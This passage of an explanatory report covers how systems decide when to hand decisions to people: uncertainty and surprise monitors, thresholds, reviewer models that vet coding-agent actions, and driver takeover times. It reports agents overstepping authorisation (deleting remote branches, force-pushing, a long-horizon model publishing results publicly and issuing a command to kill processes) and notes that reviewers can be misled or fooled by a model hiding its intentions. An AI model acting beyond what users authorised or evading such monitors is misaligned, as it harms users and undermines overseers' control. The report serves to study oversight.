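The test did not examine whether worse calibration reduces the benefit in real models, although that is the paper's central claim. It also used one fixed threshold instead of the changing thresholds the paper derives, and it covered only one pair of models and one set of tasks. The result also does not carry over directly to a human helper, because a developer who received 37 per cent of an agent's tasks, each with a half-written answer, would be doing much of the agent's work.

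### Disagreement and unfamiliar inputs

A monitor can ask several models the same question, or ask one model several times, and measure how often the answers differ. For written answers, it can group answers that mean the same thing and then compute the entropy across the groups. This measure, called *semantic entropy*, avoids false alarms caused by differences in wording.

Disagreement between models can expose a confident error if one of them doesn't share it. But models often fail on the same cases. In the coding test, the larger model failed 44 per cent of the tasks that the smaller one failed, and only about 4 per cent of those the smaller one solved. Two models that both fail may still disagree by giving different wrong answers. Even so, a designer can't treat the two models' errors as independent.

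A monitor can also test whether the input itself is unusual. For example, it can describe each input as a list of numbers, measure its distance from the nearest training examples, and flag it if that distance is greater than for 99 per cent of ordinary inputs. This could catch the horse-drawn carriage. But it could also flag a bus because of its new paint, and it would miss an ordinary command that the agent runs in the wrong folder.

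This test is designed to flag 1 per cent of ordinary inputs, so a taxi that tests ten images a second would raise a false alarm every ten seconds on average. A practical monitor would have to wait for several unusual images in a row before raising an alarm, which uses up part of the time budget.

### Surprising outcomes

A system that predicts the results of its actions can compare each prediction with what happens. Conlon and colleagues built a robot that does this. Before setting off, the robot simulates its journey and stores a predicted range of positions for each moment. Every second during the journey, it computes a *surprise index*, the probability of an observation more extreme than the actual one. An index near 1 means the robot is where the simulation predicted, and an index near 0 means its position is very surprising.

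Suppose the robot's predicted position is 4 metres along the path, with a standard deviation of half a metre, and its actual position is 3 metres. The observation is two standard deviations from the prediction, so the index is about 0.05. If the index falls below a chosen threshold, the robot runs ten new simulations from its current position and reports how confident it is of finishing on time.

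The researchers ran 20 episodes in each of three conditions, first in simulation and then with a real wheeled robot. The average index was:

| Condition | Simulation | Real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Rough ground that the robot's model included | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| The same rough ground, missing from the model | 0.16 | 0.60 |
| An unexpected obstacle blocking the path | 0.08 | 0.26 |

The ground was equally rough in the first two rows, but the index fell only when the roughness was unexpected. A robot that correctly predicts a bad outcome therefore raises no alarm at this stage. The index can also miss trouble if the predictions are so vague that almost any outcome fits them. Because it compares predictions with outcomes, it comes too late to prevent actions such as deleting a file.

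A more sensitive threshold made the robot's reports more accurate but took more time. Each surprise check took 0.003 seconds, while the new simulations took about 46 seconds on average. A 46-second delay is acceptable for a robot that has stopped in front of a box but far too long for a car on a motorway.

In ten further runs, a box blocked the robot's path, the robot reported "very bad confidence", and a supervisor drove it around the box and returned control. The supervisor was the paper's first author, so the runs show that the sequence works but not that it helps an ordinary operator.

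The surprise index is part of a wider framework, which *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) later set out in full. The framework rates a robot's competence on five factors, including the likely outcome, the quality of its planning and how well its model matches reality. The paper works out only the first two in detail and describes the others as hard to compute. It tests the framework numerically and leaves studies with human operators to other papers.

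### Stalled progress

A monitor can also check whether the system is making progress. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026) used two such checks as a baseline for an exploring robot. One raises an alert if the robot moves less than 4 centimetres in more than 12 seconds, and the other if it covers no new ground in 10 seconds. A coding agent could similarly ask for help after, for example, the same test has failed three times.

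These rules don't need to identify the cause of a problem, and they work even when the model is confident. Their weakness is that they measure activity, so they treat an agent that quickly deletes the wrong database as making progress and one waiting for a slow but necessary calculation as stuck.

### Setting the threshold

To set a threshold, a designer can run the monitor on past decisions whose correct answers are known and count its errors at several settings. Suppose 50 of 1,000 decisions are wrong. Setting A flags 100 decisions, including 40 of the wrong ones, while the more sensitive setting B flags 300, including 48 of the wrong ones.

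Compared with A, B makes 200 more requests and finds 8 more errors, or one for every 25 extra requests. If the person corrects every flagged error, B is better only when one error costs more than 25 requests. The same calculation covers never asking and always asking:

| Setting | Requests | Errors missed | Cheapest when one error costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 0 | 50 | less than 2.5 requests |
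| A | 100 | 10 | 2.5 to 25 requests |
| B | 300 | 2 | 25 to 350 requests |
| Always ask | 1,000 | 0 | more than 350 requests |

The choice between A and B depends on the extra requests made under B, and only 4 per cent of those concern a real error. The average for all requests under B is 16 per cent, which can make the extra ones seem more useful than they are.

The person will not correct every flagged error. If they correct half, B is better only when one error is worse than 50 requests. If the extra requests lower the share they correct from 90 per cent under A to 70 per cent under B, they correct 36 errors with A and about 34 with B, so B is worse however bad an error is.

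Human help can make a robot perform worse. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), an earlier study from Jiang's group, found that people generally improved a robot's exploration in three of four scenarios. In the fourth, the robot did better alone, and some novices' interventions reduced its performance.

The counts are also uncertain. The comparison of A and B is based on only 8 errors, and if another sample had produced 4, the break-even point would be 50 requests instead of 25. Somebody also has to check at least a random sample of the decisions that the monitor did not flag, because the errors it missed would otherwise go unnoticed.

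Combining several signals catches more kinds of error but adds false alarms. If a monitor requests help whenever any of six signals fires, and each fires on 2 per cent of good decisions independently of the others, it flags about 11 per cent of good decisions.

### Thresholds that adapt

A fixed threshold can become outdated if the system keeps learning. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026) explains that in robot learning, a person often takes over when the robot makes a mistake, and the correction becomes training data. After enough corrections, the robot may perform well at a confidence level that once signalled trouble. A simple remedy is to flag a fixed share of recent decisions, such as the 5 per cent with the lowest confidence. This keeps the person's workload steady, but it flags too few decisions when the robot is performing badly and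 too many when it is performing well.

Jiang and colleagues instead trained a robot to vary its requests for help according to the situation. Its neural network learns to predict how much progress the robot would make alone and how much it would make after a person helps. In practice, the robot asks mostly when predicted progress alone is low, and within those cases it asks more often when predicted progress after help is high. The prediction of progress after help plays a similar role to h in the expected-cost rule.

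They trained it on simulated missions and then tested it with 20 people, mostly novices, who supervised a four-legged robot exploring outdoors. Each person completed three ten-minute sessions in random order, while also checking the robot's labels for objects it had photographed. The averages per session were:

| | No alerts | Fixed rules | Learned requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored (m²) | 569 | 596 | 678 |
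| Alerts | none | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Successful alerts | n/a | 47% | 63% |
| Workload score | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

An alert counted as successful if the person intervened and the robot made progress before the next alert. Fewer alerts leave more time for both, so the rise in the success rate from 47 to 63 per cent partly reflects the definition. The explored area, which does not depend on this definition, was 14 per cent larger with the learned alerts than with the fixed rules. However, participants did not rate the learned alerts as significantly more useful.

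A much simpler method may achieve much of the gain. In simulation, nearly 60 per cent of the full method's improvement in explored area over the fixed rules came from simply requesting help when predicted progress was below 0.2 and the predicted benefit of help was above 0.2. Neither method keeps learning during a mission, so both adapt to the situation but not to a new operator's habits.

### How people and language models differ

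A language model can also serve as the monitor, but its implicit threshold for stepping in may be very different from a person's. *AI Assistants Overassist* (Teo, Jain and colleagues, July 2026) compared people and language models in the role of a "teacher" watching a simulated student, itself a small language model, reason through a problem. The student's text appeared 50 characters at a time, and after each piece the teacher could wait or step in with a message, which it could do only once.

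Fifty people and four language models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, decided whether and when to step in on a student's reasoning about 30 brain teasers. The half of the people who saw the text piece by piece stepped in 74 per cent of the time, on average 74 per cent of the way through the reasoning. The models stepped in 94 per cent of the time, and only 24 per cent of the way through.

The student got 24 of the 30 problems wrong on its own, so stepping in often was not unreasonable. On the six it would have solved, the models stepped in 72 per cent of the time and the people 37 per cent. Together with the overall rates, these figures imply that the models stepped in on nearly all of the problems the student got wrong, and the people on about 83 per cent. Judged as monitors, the models made more needless interventions but missed fewer necessary ones, much like setting B compared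 with setting A.

Other teachers, both people and models, saw the student's full reasoning before deciding whether to step in, and the models were also told whether the answer was right. On the six problems the student solved, the models never stepped in, while the people did so 40 per cent of the time, sometimes to praise the student or correct a faulty step that had still led to a right answer. The models' needless interventions therefore came largely from judging unfinished work. Telling the models to step in only if truly necessary made little difference.

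The experiment concerned tutoring, where early help can deprive a student of the chance to learn. Monitoring has different priorities, and waiting until three-quarters of the way through would be a poor policy for a command that deletes files in its first second. The monitor's designer would have to measure both kinds of error on the system's own decisions, at the point where the monitor must decide.

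## Checking each action with a second model before it runs

Developers who have to approve every command soon stop reading them, so during 2026 the makers of coding agents began letting most actions run within fixed limits without review and having a second AI model (the *reviewer*) check the rest. The agent turns to a person only when the reviewer keeps blocking it.

*Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced Anthropic's version of this check as a research preview for Team customers. Willison (2026), in a post with the same title, dates the launch to 24 March 2026. OpenAI released Auto-review for Codex, its coding agent, in late April. Google's Gemini CLI also has an optional reviewer, according to *AuthorityLens* (2026), which audited the program in August.

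### How auto mode sorts actions

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains the original design. The post appeared between the launch and 4 April, when Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, cited its error rates. It describes three tiers:

1. Actions that cannot change anything, such as reading or searching files, run at once. So do actions that match an allow rule the user has written.
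2. Edits to files inside the project folder also run at once, because the developer can inspect and undo them with version control, which is software that records every change to a project.
3. Everything else goes to the reviewer, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project.

While auto mode is on, it suspends allow rules so broad that they would let almost any command skip the third tier.

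The reviewer's instructions contain more than twenty rules for blocking actions. They cover destroying data or sending it outside, weakening security, relying on code or services the agent has no reason to trust, and bypassing other people's review. Exceptions allow harmless actions that technically break a rule, such as installing a software package that the project already lists.

The reviewer must also judge whether the user authorised an action, which is a stricter test than whether the action helps with the user's goal. In the following two cases, the agent was trying to help but may have gone beyond what the user authorised. In one, from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work within a project), and it tried to delete branches on the remote server, although the user may have meant only the local ones. In the other, a user asked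 an agent to cancel a job, and it picked the one with the most similar name, which could have belonged to somebody else.

### Two stages, and what the reviewer reads

The reviewer works in two stages. In the first, the model answers yes or no in a single token, with instructions to block if in doubt. If it allows the action, the action runs. If it blocks the action, the same model reads the same input again and reasons at length before making the final decision. Most actions pass the first stage, so only a few need the slow reasoning.

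The second stage can overturn a block but cannot add one. It therefore reduces needless blocks, and any mistake it makes lets through a dangerous action that the first stage had stopped.

In the original design, the reviewer reads only the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations because an agent could argue persuasively for a bad action, for example by claiming that the user had implicitly approved it. It also removes the results of actions, such as the contents of files and web pages, because an attacker can hide instructions there (*prompt injection*). A separate program scans those results and warns the agent about suspicious text.

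Without the agent's explanations and results, the reviewer sometimes lacks information it needs. If the agent tries to cancel a job whose number the user never mentioned, the reviewer cannot tell whether the agent looked the number up or invented it. Still, when Anthropic put the explanations and results back in, the reviewer missed more dangerous actions. Removing the user's messages along with the explanations and results produced the fewest misses, but the reviewer then blocked actions the user had plainly asked for.

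The reviewer has changed since the spring. It originally ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, but Anthropic's later documentation lists Sonnet 5 as the default. It now also reads the project's standing instructions. Before a command that would discard unsaved work, it receives a report on whether any exists.

### After a block

When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way to proceed. A needless block therefore usually leads to only one retry, and the user doesn't have to do anything. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and goes back to asking the user to approve actions.

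In the original version, an unattended run ended when it reached either limit. According to the later documentation, the blocked action still does not run, but the agent keeps working, so a few needless blocks don't end a long task halfway through. However, the limits were also meant to stop an agent that repeatedly pushes towards a harmful result, and they no longer do so in unattended runs.

The reviewer's needless blocks tend to occur in runs. Anthropic says that repeated blocks usually mean the reviewer lacks information about the user's systems, so it makes the same mistake each time. If the errors were independent, at a rate of 0.4 per cent each, the chance of three needless blocks in a row would be about one in 16 million.

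### Error rates

Anthropic tested the reviewer on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions and on 52 real actions in which an agent had overreached. It also used 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data outside. The results were:

| | Harmless actions blocked | Real overreaching actions allowed | Synthetic data leaks allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

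The 52 actions came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it later. The test therefore leaves out overreaching that nobody noticed, which the reviewer may also be more likely to miss.

What these rates mean for a user depends on how common dangerous actions are. Suppose that 10,000 actions reach the reviewer and 10 of them are dangerous:

| | First stage alone | Both stages |
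|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked | about 849 | about 40 |
| Dangerous actions blocked | about 9 | about 8 |
| Dangerous actions allowed | about 1 | about 2 |

With both stages, only 8 of the 48 blocks stop a dangerous action, even though the reviewer wrongly blocks just 0.4 per cent of harmless actions. This is because harmless actions outnumber dangerous ones by 999 to 1. If 100 of the 10,000 actions were dangerous, about two-thirds of the blocks would be correct.

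The second stage prevents about 809 needless blocks and lets through about one more dangerous action. More exactly, it prevents about 780 needless blocks for each extra miss, so it is worthwhile unless a miss does more harm than 780 needless blocks.

The second stage matters because frequent needless blocks would soon bring the person back. With the first stage alone, a session would reach the limit of twenty blocks after about 235 harmless actions, compared with about 5,000 with both stages. The developer would then be approving commands by hand again, probably without much care. If a needless block led only to a retry, the second stage would not seem worthwhile, since 780 retries are probably less harmful than one deleted database.

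Anthropic later strengthened the reviewer with help from Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, which inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic reported in August that the share of attacks the reviewer missed had fallen from 12 to 7 per cent. The test included attacks that Apollo had kept secret from Anthropic, so the company could not have tuned the reviewer to those. The 7 per cent does not replace the earlier 17 per cent, which measured how often the reviewer missed an agent's well-meant overreaching.

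### Misreading consent

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. For example, when a user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of changes to a project), the reviewer took this as permission to force-push, which overwrites the project's shared history. In other cases, it treated approval of one action as permission for a similar one. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions but found no fix that did more good than harm.

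Ji and colleagues stress-tested auto mode with 128 requests in which the goal was clear but the target, the scale or the risk was not, and judged 253 of the resulting actions. Auto mode allowed 81.0 per cent of the actions it should have stopped. More than a third of the actions never reached the reviewer, because the fixed rules had already allowed them. Of the actions that did reach it, the reviewer missed 70.3 per cent of the dangerous ones and blocked 31.9 per cent of the harmless ones.

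Ji and colleagues say that their figures do not contradict Anthropic's, because they deliberately chose ambiguous requests. They also tested an early version. But people often give vague instructions, and those who do should expect far more misses than the 17 per cent figure suggests.

Anthropic's later documentation sets stricter rules for consent. To lift a block, the user has to name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous. For example, "You can force-push" is not enough unless the user also names the branch. The approval normally covers one action, and the user cannot lift some blocks at all.

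A user can prohibit an action much more easily than permit one. If the user writes "don't push", the reviewer blocks every push until the user lifts the restriction, and the agent cannot decide for itself that the reason no longer applies. However, the reviewer finds such restrictions by rereading the conversation, so a restriction can be lost if the program shortens a long conversation to save space. A deny rule in the settings still applies after the conversation is shortened.

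### Codex Auto-review

OpenAI's design relies more on a *sandbox*, which limits what a program can access while it runs. According to OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox*, Codex can by default change files in the project folder and read most files on the computer, but it cannot use the network. When the agent needs to go beyond these limits, it asks for permission. Auto-review sends that request to a second Codex agent instead of a person, but the limits stay the same.

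Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from use inside OpenAI. The sandbox allowed 9,280 of them without review. The reviewer approved 713 of the remaining 720 and denied 7. After four of the denials, the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. The user therefore received 3 requests instead of 720.

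An approval rate of 99 per cent shows that the reviewer rarely blocks an action, but not that it is safe, since a reviewer that approved everything would score 100 per cent. Trębacz and colleagues tested safety with synthetic cases. The reviewer stopped 90.3 per cent of those in which an agent overreached by transferring data, weakening security or doing something irreversible, and 99.3 per cent of prompt injections of three kinds. The injection figure fell to 90.2 per cent when the researchers included attacks that delete or tamper with data, though they say that most of the additional misses were not serious.

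OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation shows that this reviewer reads more than Anthropic's. Its input includes the agent's visible updates and the results of relevant actions, but not the agent's private reasoning. It can also look things up, as long as this changes nothing. It should therefore be able to check where a job number came from, but it is also exposed to the agent's arguments and to any hostile text in a file. Anthropic's experiments support removing this material, but they tested only Anthropic's own reviewer.

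Auto-review stops the agent's current turn after 3 denials in a row, or 10 among the last 50 reviews. The user can then approve one denied action for one retry. The reviewer checks that action again and can refuse it despite the user's approval if the organisation's policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial.

Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge the limits of their system. Testers misled the reviewer into approving commands, and the company does not expect any system of this type to give firm guarantees. The reviewer also offers little protection against a model that deliberately hides its intentions, which could make a harmful request look harmless.

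The reviewer also does not examine actions inside the sandbox, where 93 per cent of the actions in OpenAI's example took place. OpenAI acknowledges that an agent can still do harm there, so a designer has to choose the sandbox's limits as carefully as the reviewer's rules. If the reviewer receives too many routine requests, OpenAI recommends small, specific changes to the limits. For example, allowing one test command is safer than allowing every Python script.

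### Why the two products cannot be ranked

The 17 per cent of overreaching actions that Anthropic's reviewer missed cannot be meaningfully compared with the 9.7 per cent that OpenAI's missed. Each company tested its own product on cases it had chosen, and Anthropic used 52 real actions while OpenAI used synthetic ones. The two reviewers also do different jobs, because the fixed limits in front of them let different actions through.

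Trajectory Labs ran the only direct comparison so far, which Anthropic commissioned. It covered only prompt injection, with 72 scenarios run ten times each. No attack succeeded against the Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83 per cent succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. But on average only 0.09 per cent succeeded against the latest Claude models when they ran with no permission checks. The difference between the products therefore comes mainly from the agents, and the result is little evidence about the quality of the reviewers.

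The test is more informative about Auto-review alone. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03 per cent of the time without the sandbox and the reviewer, so the two together prevented about 70 per cent of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. OpenAI has since released a newer version.

### Commands with hidden effects

Even a reviewer that fully understands what the user wants can fail if it does not know what a command will do. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, give the example of a developer who asks an agent to remove temporary build files and recompile a program. The agent proposes the same command in two projects. In one, the build instructions delete only the temporary files, but in the other they also delete the source code. A reviewer that reads only the request and the command receives the same input in both cases.

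One system runs a command first and then decides whether to keep the result. It saves a copy of the agent's isolated working environment, disconnects the environment from the network, and runs the command there. It records which files the command changes, whether it reads passwords, and whether it tries to connect to another computer. A model then compares a short report of these effects with the user's request. If the model approves, the system keeps the result. Otherwise, it restores the saved copy.

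Wu and colleagues tested this on 102 pairs of tasks. The request and the command were the same within each pair, but in one version the tool also deleted or overwrote a file it should have left alone. They gave the reviewer different information each time:

| What the reviewer had | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless versions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No reviewer | 71.6% | n/a |
| The conversation and the command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
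| The same, plus its own prediction of the effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus the observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Predicting the effects prevented slightly more harm than observing them, but only because the reviewer blocked most commands of this kind, harmless or not. With the observed effects, the reviewer could tell harmful commands from harmless ones, so it allowed fewer harmful commands and blocked fewer harmless ones than when it saw only the conversation and the command.

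The benefit was smaller on a broader set of 682 tasks. The share that ended in harm fell from 19.7 per cent with no reviewer to 6.7 per cent, but the share that the agent completed safely also fell, from 57.4 to 48.6 per cent. Wu and colleagues also ran auto mode on both sets, but with a different model as the reviewer, so those results do not measure Anthropic's product.

Running the command first adds only about half a second when the reviewer allows it. But the method works only for effects the system can undo. It can restore a deleted file but cannot recall an email, so the trial run has no network connection. A command may also behave differently the next time it runs.

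### What the person no longer sees

Under this arrangement, the person sees only the actions that a fallible model refers to them. In the example with 10,000 reviewed actions, about two dangerous ones run without anyone being asked to approve them. A developer who had to approve every command would at least have a chance to notice them.

The benefit of asking a developer to approve commands depends on how many dangerous ones the developer catches. If ten of 10,000 requests were dangerous, a developer who caught 13.6 per cent of dangerous commands, as the testers in Anthropic's study did, would answer all 10,000 requests and stop one or two of the ten. The second model stops about eight. To do better, the developer would have to catch more than 83 per cent of the dangerous commands while reviewing thousands of harmless ones.

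Many developers also skip approvals altogether. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks switched off. In those sessions, the reviewer adds a check where there was none.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3 per cent contained a severe harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence for auto mode than it looks, because users chose the mode themselves and some may have chosen manual approval for riskier work. A model also graded the harm, and the figures do not show how often sessions of each kind were flagged.

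There is therefore a strong case for replacing routine approvals, but not the few decisions that a person would examine carefully. Anthropic says that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who already reviews every action with care, and it advises people to check high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. A designer can keep a short list of actions that always go to a person. In Claude Code, an "ask" rule sends these actions to the developer even when auto mode is on, so a mistake by the reviewing model cannot hide them.

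The remaining misses are hard to find. In the same example, the reviewer allows about 9,950 actions, about two of them dangerous. A random sample of 500 allowed actions has less than a 10% chance of including either one. A team that wants to learn about its misses should therefore sample the riskier types of action more heavily, or examine whole sessions.

### Monitoring sequences of actions

Reviewing whole sessions also matters because some harm builds up gradually. An agent tidying a shared folder might delete old files one at a time, with a plausible reason for each. After 300 deletions, a colleague's project is gone, although no single deletion looked serious enough to block. *Benchmarks for Trajectory Safety Evaluation and Diagnosis in OpenClaw and Codex* (2026) lists a related failure, in which an agent uses several tools in ways that are harmless separately but harmful together.

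A second model that checks only whether the next action is acceptable can miss harm that builds up gradually, even if it can see the earlier actions. Detecting it requires assessing what the whole sequence is leading to.

OpenAI encountered this problem with an internal model built to work alone for very long periods. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) reports that the model was unusually persistent and took unwanted actions that earlier tests had not revealed. It once published results on a public website, although it had been told to post them only in the company's internal chat. It also became worse at remembering instructions as its sessions grew longer. OpenAI paused access to the model, trained it to retain instructions better, and added a monitor that examines the whole sequence of actions so far.

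If this monitor detects signs that the model is ignoring a restriction, it can pause the session and alert the user. The user then reviews what the model has done and decides whether it may continue. This is a much larger decision than approving a single action, because the user may have to make sense of hours of work.

To test the monitor, OpenAI recreated a few situations in which the model had misbehaved. The company says the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions and missed only low-severity ones. It gives no detection rate, and the model did not always repeat its earlier behaviour, so the size of the improvement is unclear.

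The severity ratings are also open to question. In one of the missed cases, the model issued a command that would have shut down every process it had permission to stop on that machine, but the command timed out before it took effect. Rating the case as minor makes sense if severity means the damage done, but a monitor should also account for what would have happened if the command had worked.

OpenAI also has a model review its internal agents' sessions after they end, AI News reports. The model reads the complete record of each session, including the agent's reasoning, and assigns it a severity level within 30 minutes of completion. This can reveal problems that earlier checks missed and help the company improve its safeguards, but it comes too late to stop the actions in that session.

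A monitor that runs during the session can intervene earlier, but not before the first harmful action. It could detect the pattern only after several deletions in the shared folder, and those files would already be gone. It therefore works best when the system can undo the early actions, for example by keeping deleted files for a few days.

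## Working out how long an answer will take

Detecting a problem helps only if a person can answer within the time budget.

### Building the budget

Suppose a driverless taxi is travelling at 40 km/h (11.1 metres per second) when it detects cones 150 metres ahead. At that speed it will reach them in 13.5 seconds, but it needs room to stop if nobody answers. Gentle braking at 2 metres per second squared takes 31 metres, so the taxi must start braking after 119 metres. It covers that distance in 10.7 seconds, which is the time budget for an answer, because any later answer arrives when the taxi is already stopping.

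A designer might set these limits:

| Step | Limit (seconds) |
|---|---|
| The monitor detects that the cones need a person's judgement | 1.0 |
| The request and the camera pictures reach the operations centre | 0.5 |
| The request waits for a free operator | 1.0 |
| The operator notices it | 1.5 |
| The operator understands the scene | 3.5 |
| The operator decides | 1.0 |
| The operator enters the answer | 1.0 |
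| The answer travels back and the taxi checks it | 1.0 |
| Total | 10.5 |

This leaves 0.2 seconds to spare. If the monitor waits one more second for a clearer picture, the operator has one second less to understand the scene. At 20 km/h the budget would be 25.6 seconds, more than twice as long, because the taxi would cover the distance more slowly and need less room to stop.

The calculation for a software agent is similar, although the times are usually longer. If an agent's access to a server expires in ten minutes and its next job takes two, the developer has to approve the job within eight.

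### Why percentiles do not simply add up

Adding the average times of the steps gives the average time of the whole handover. But a designer needs either a guaranteed maximum for each step or a high percentile, such as the 99th, which is the time that only 1 per cent of cases exceed.

Adding the guaranteed maximum times of a handover's steps gives a guaranteed maximum for the total, but adding their percentiles generally does not give the percentile of the total. Suppose a step takes 1 second in 96 per cent of cases and 20 seconds in the other 4 per cent. Its 95th percentile is 1 second. If a handover consists of two such steps, independent of each other, adding their 95th percentiles gives 2 seconds. But at least one step is slow in 7.8 per cent of handovers, so the true 95th percentile of the total is 21 seconds.

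Adding percentiles can also overestimate the total delay. Many delays roughly follow an exponential distribution, in which short waits are common and long ones increasingly rare. If two independent steps follow this pattern and average 5 seconds each, each has a 95th percentile of about 15 seconds. Adding these gives 30 seconds, but the 95th percentile of the total is about 24 seconds because both steps are rarely slow at once. If a tired operator or a poor connection slows both steps together, the true figure is closer to 30 seconds.

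A safer method is to add up each step's chance of exceeding its limit. If each of the taxi's eight steps stays within its limit 99 per cent of the time, at most 8 per cent of handovers will take longer than 10.5 seconds, even if the steps affect each other. To guarantee that no more than 1 per cent of handovers are late, the designer could require each step to meet its limit in 99.875 per cent of cases.

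This method is cautious, since a fast step can make up for a slow one. Timing handovers from start to finish and taking the percentile of those totals is more accurate, but it requires a lot of data because only about one in 1,000 handovers will exceed the 99.9th percentile.

### How long drivers take

In a typical experiment on *takeover time*, a volunteer sits in a driving simulator and does something else while the car drives itself. An alert sounds a few seconds before the car reaches an obstacle, and the researchers measure how long the volunteer takes to steer or brake.

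*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The studies' mean takeover times averaged 2.72 seconds but ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. At 130 km/h, a car travels about 98 metres in 2.72 seconds.

Some of this variation comes from what the driver was doing. Comparisons within studies found that:

- holding a device such as a phone or tablet added 1.33 seconds on average;
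- looking at something without holding it added 0.29 seconds;
- taking over for a second time was 1.00 second faster than the first;
- an alert with sound or vibration was 1.41 seconds faster than a purely visual one, though few studies compared them.

Practice makes these results harder for designers to apply. Most of the studies tested each volunteer under several conditions, so the volunteers had recent practice, while a car owner may go months without an urgent request.

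Drivers also take over more slowly when they have more warning. The slowest average, nearly 20 seconds, came from a study with a 60-second countdown, which gave drivers little reason to hurry. According to *Predicting Driver Takeover Time in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021), earlier meta-analyses found that each extra second of warning adds 0.2 to 0.3 seconds to takeover time. A long takeover time can therefore mean that the driver was unhurried rather than unable to respond.

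Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles on takeovers. The experiments they list include these, by Gold, Melcher, Dogan and Shahini, each with colleagues, and by Huang and Pitts:

| Experiment | Speed (km/h) | Warning given (seconds) | Mean takeover time (seconds) | Warning recommended (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
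| Gold, 2013 | 120 | 5 or 7 | 2.10 or 2.89 | at least 7 |
| Melcher, 2015 | 100 | 10 | median 3.5, range 1.4 to 6.7 | 10 |
| Dogan, 2021 | 110 | 4 or 8 | 2.28 or 2.80 | 8 |
| Huang and Pitts, 2022 | 97 | 4 or 7 | 1.75 or 1.79 | 7 |
| Shahini, 2023 | 64 | 5, 8 or 10 | 2.05, 2.45 or 2.60 | at least 8 |

In Gold's experiment, drivers given a 5-second warning first steered or braked with an average of 2.9 seconds left to avoid the obstacle. With a 7-second warning, they took 0.8 seconds longer to react but still had 4.1 seconds left, a gain of 1.2 seconds.

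The recommended warning times are weak evidence of how much time is enough. In eight of the eleven experiments that Liang and colleagues list, the researchers recommended a warning at least as long as the longest they had tested. Someone who compares only 4 and 7 seconds can find that 7 is better, but not that it is enough.

Some drivers take far longer than average to take over when nothing is urgent. For *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 people to take over in a simulator without time pressure, after either watching the system or reading a newspaper. People responded more slowly after reading, and their times varied more. Claims Journal (2017) reports that times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds at a simulated 70 mph. A car at that speed covers about 800 metres in 25.7 seconds. Stanton says in the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’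 in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017) that designers need to accommodate the full range of response times, not just the mean or median.

Zhang and colleagues point out that the published averages also leave out drivers who did not react at all. They warn that crashes may come from extremely slow responses, such as those of a driver who has fallen asleep, and that designers cannot use their results to determine how much warning is safe.

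It is also unclear how well simulator times apply to real roads. Only five of the 129 studies used a real car, and drivers in a simulator know they cannot get hurt. Liang and colleagues cite an analysis of 1,143 takeovers recorded by four manufacturers, which averaged about 1.1 seconds. But such records usually come from trained test drivers who are watching the road, so they are poor evidence of how quickly someone reading email would take over.

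### Hands on the wheel and control of the car

Researchers disagree about when a takeover ends. Some count it as over when the driver's hands are back on the wheel or the driver presses a button. Others wait for the first deliberate input, usually when the steering wheel turns more than 2 degrees or the brake pedal moves more than 10 per cent of its range. Liang and colleagues use the second definition, partly because the time drivers take to get physically ready barely changes with the difficulty of the situation.

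Even a deliberate input does not prove that the driver has good control. A startled driver can turn the wheel 2 degrees within a second and steer into a car in the next lane. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) explains that the safety of a takeover depends on the driver's mental load and understanding of the situation as well as on takeover time. Zhang and colleagues note that in several studies with short warnings, drivers responded quickly but hazardously, braking hard or steering sharply.

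Researchers judge the quality of control by measures such as how far the car drifts in its lane, how hard it brakes and how close it comes to a collision. These measures can conflict. A driver who brakes hard may stay well clear of the obstacle ahead but risk being hit from behind.

The time budget therefore has to extend beyond the driver's first input. Liang and colleagues propose setting it to the predicted takeover time plus a *buffer* for steadying the car and completing the manoeuvre. In the experiments for which they could calculate both, takeover took 2.65 seconds on average, and the recommended warning left an average buffer of 6.00 seconds. The buffer figure has the same weakness as the recommendations it is based on, but it suggests that most of the warning time is needed after the driver first touches the controls. In one study that tested buffers of 3 to 6 seconds, 4 seconds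 was the shortest that met the researchers' limit on collisions.

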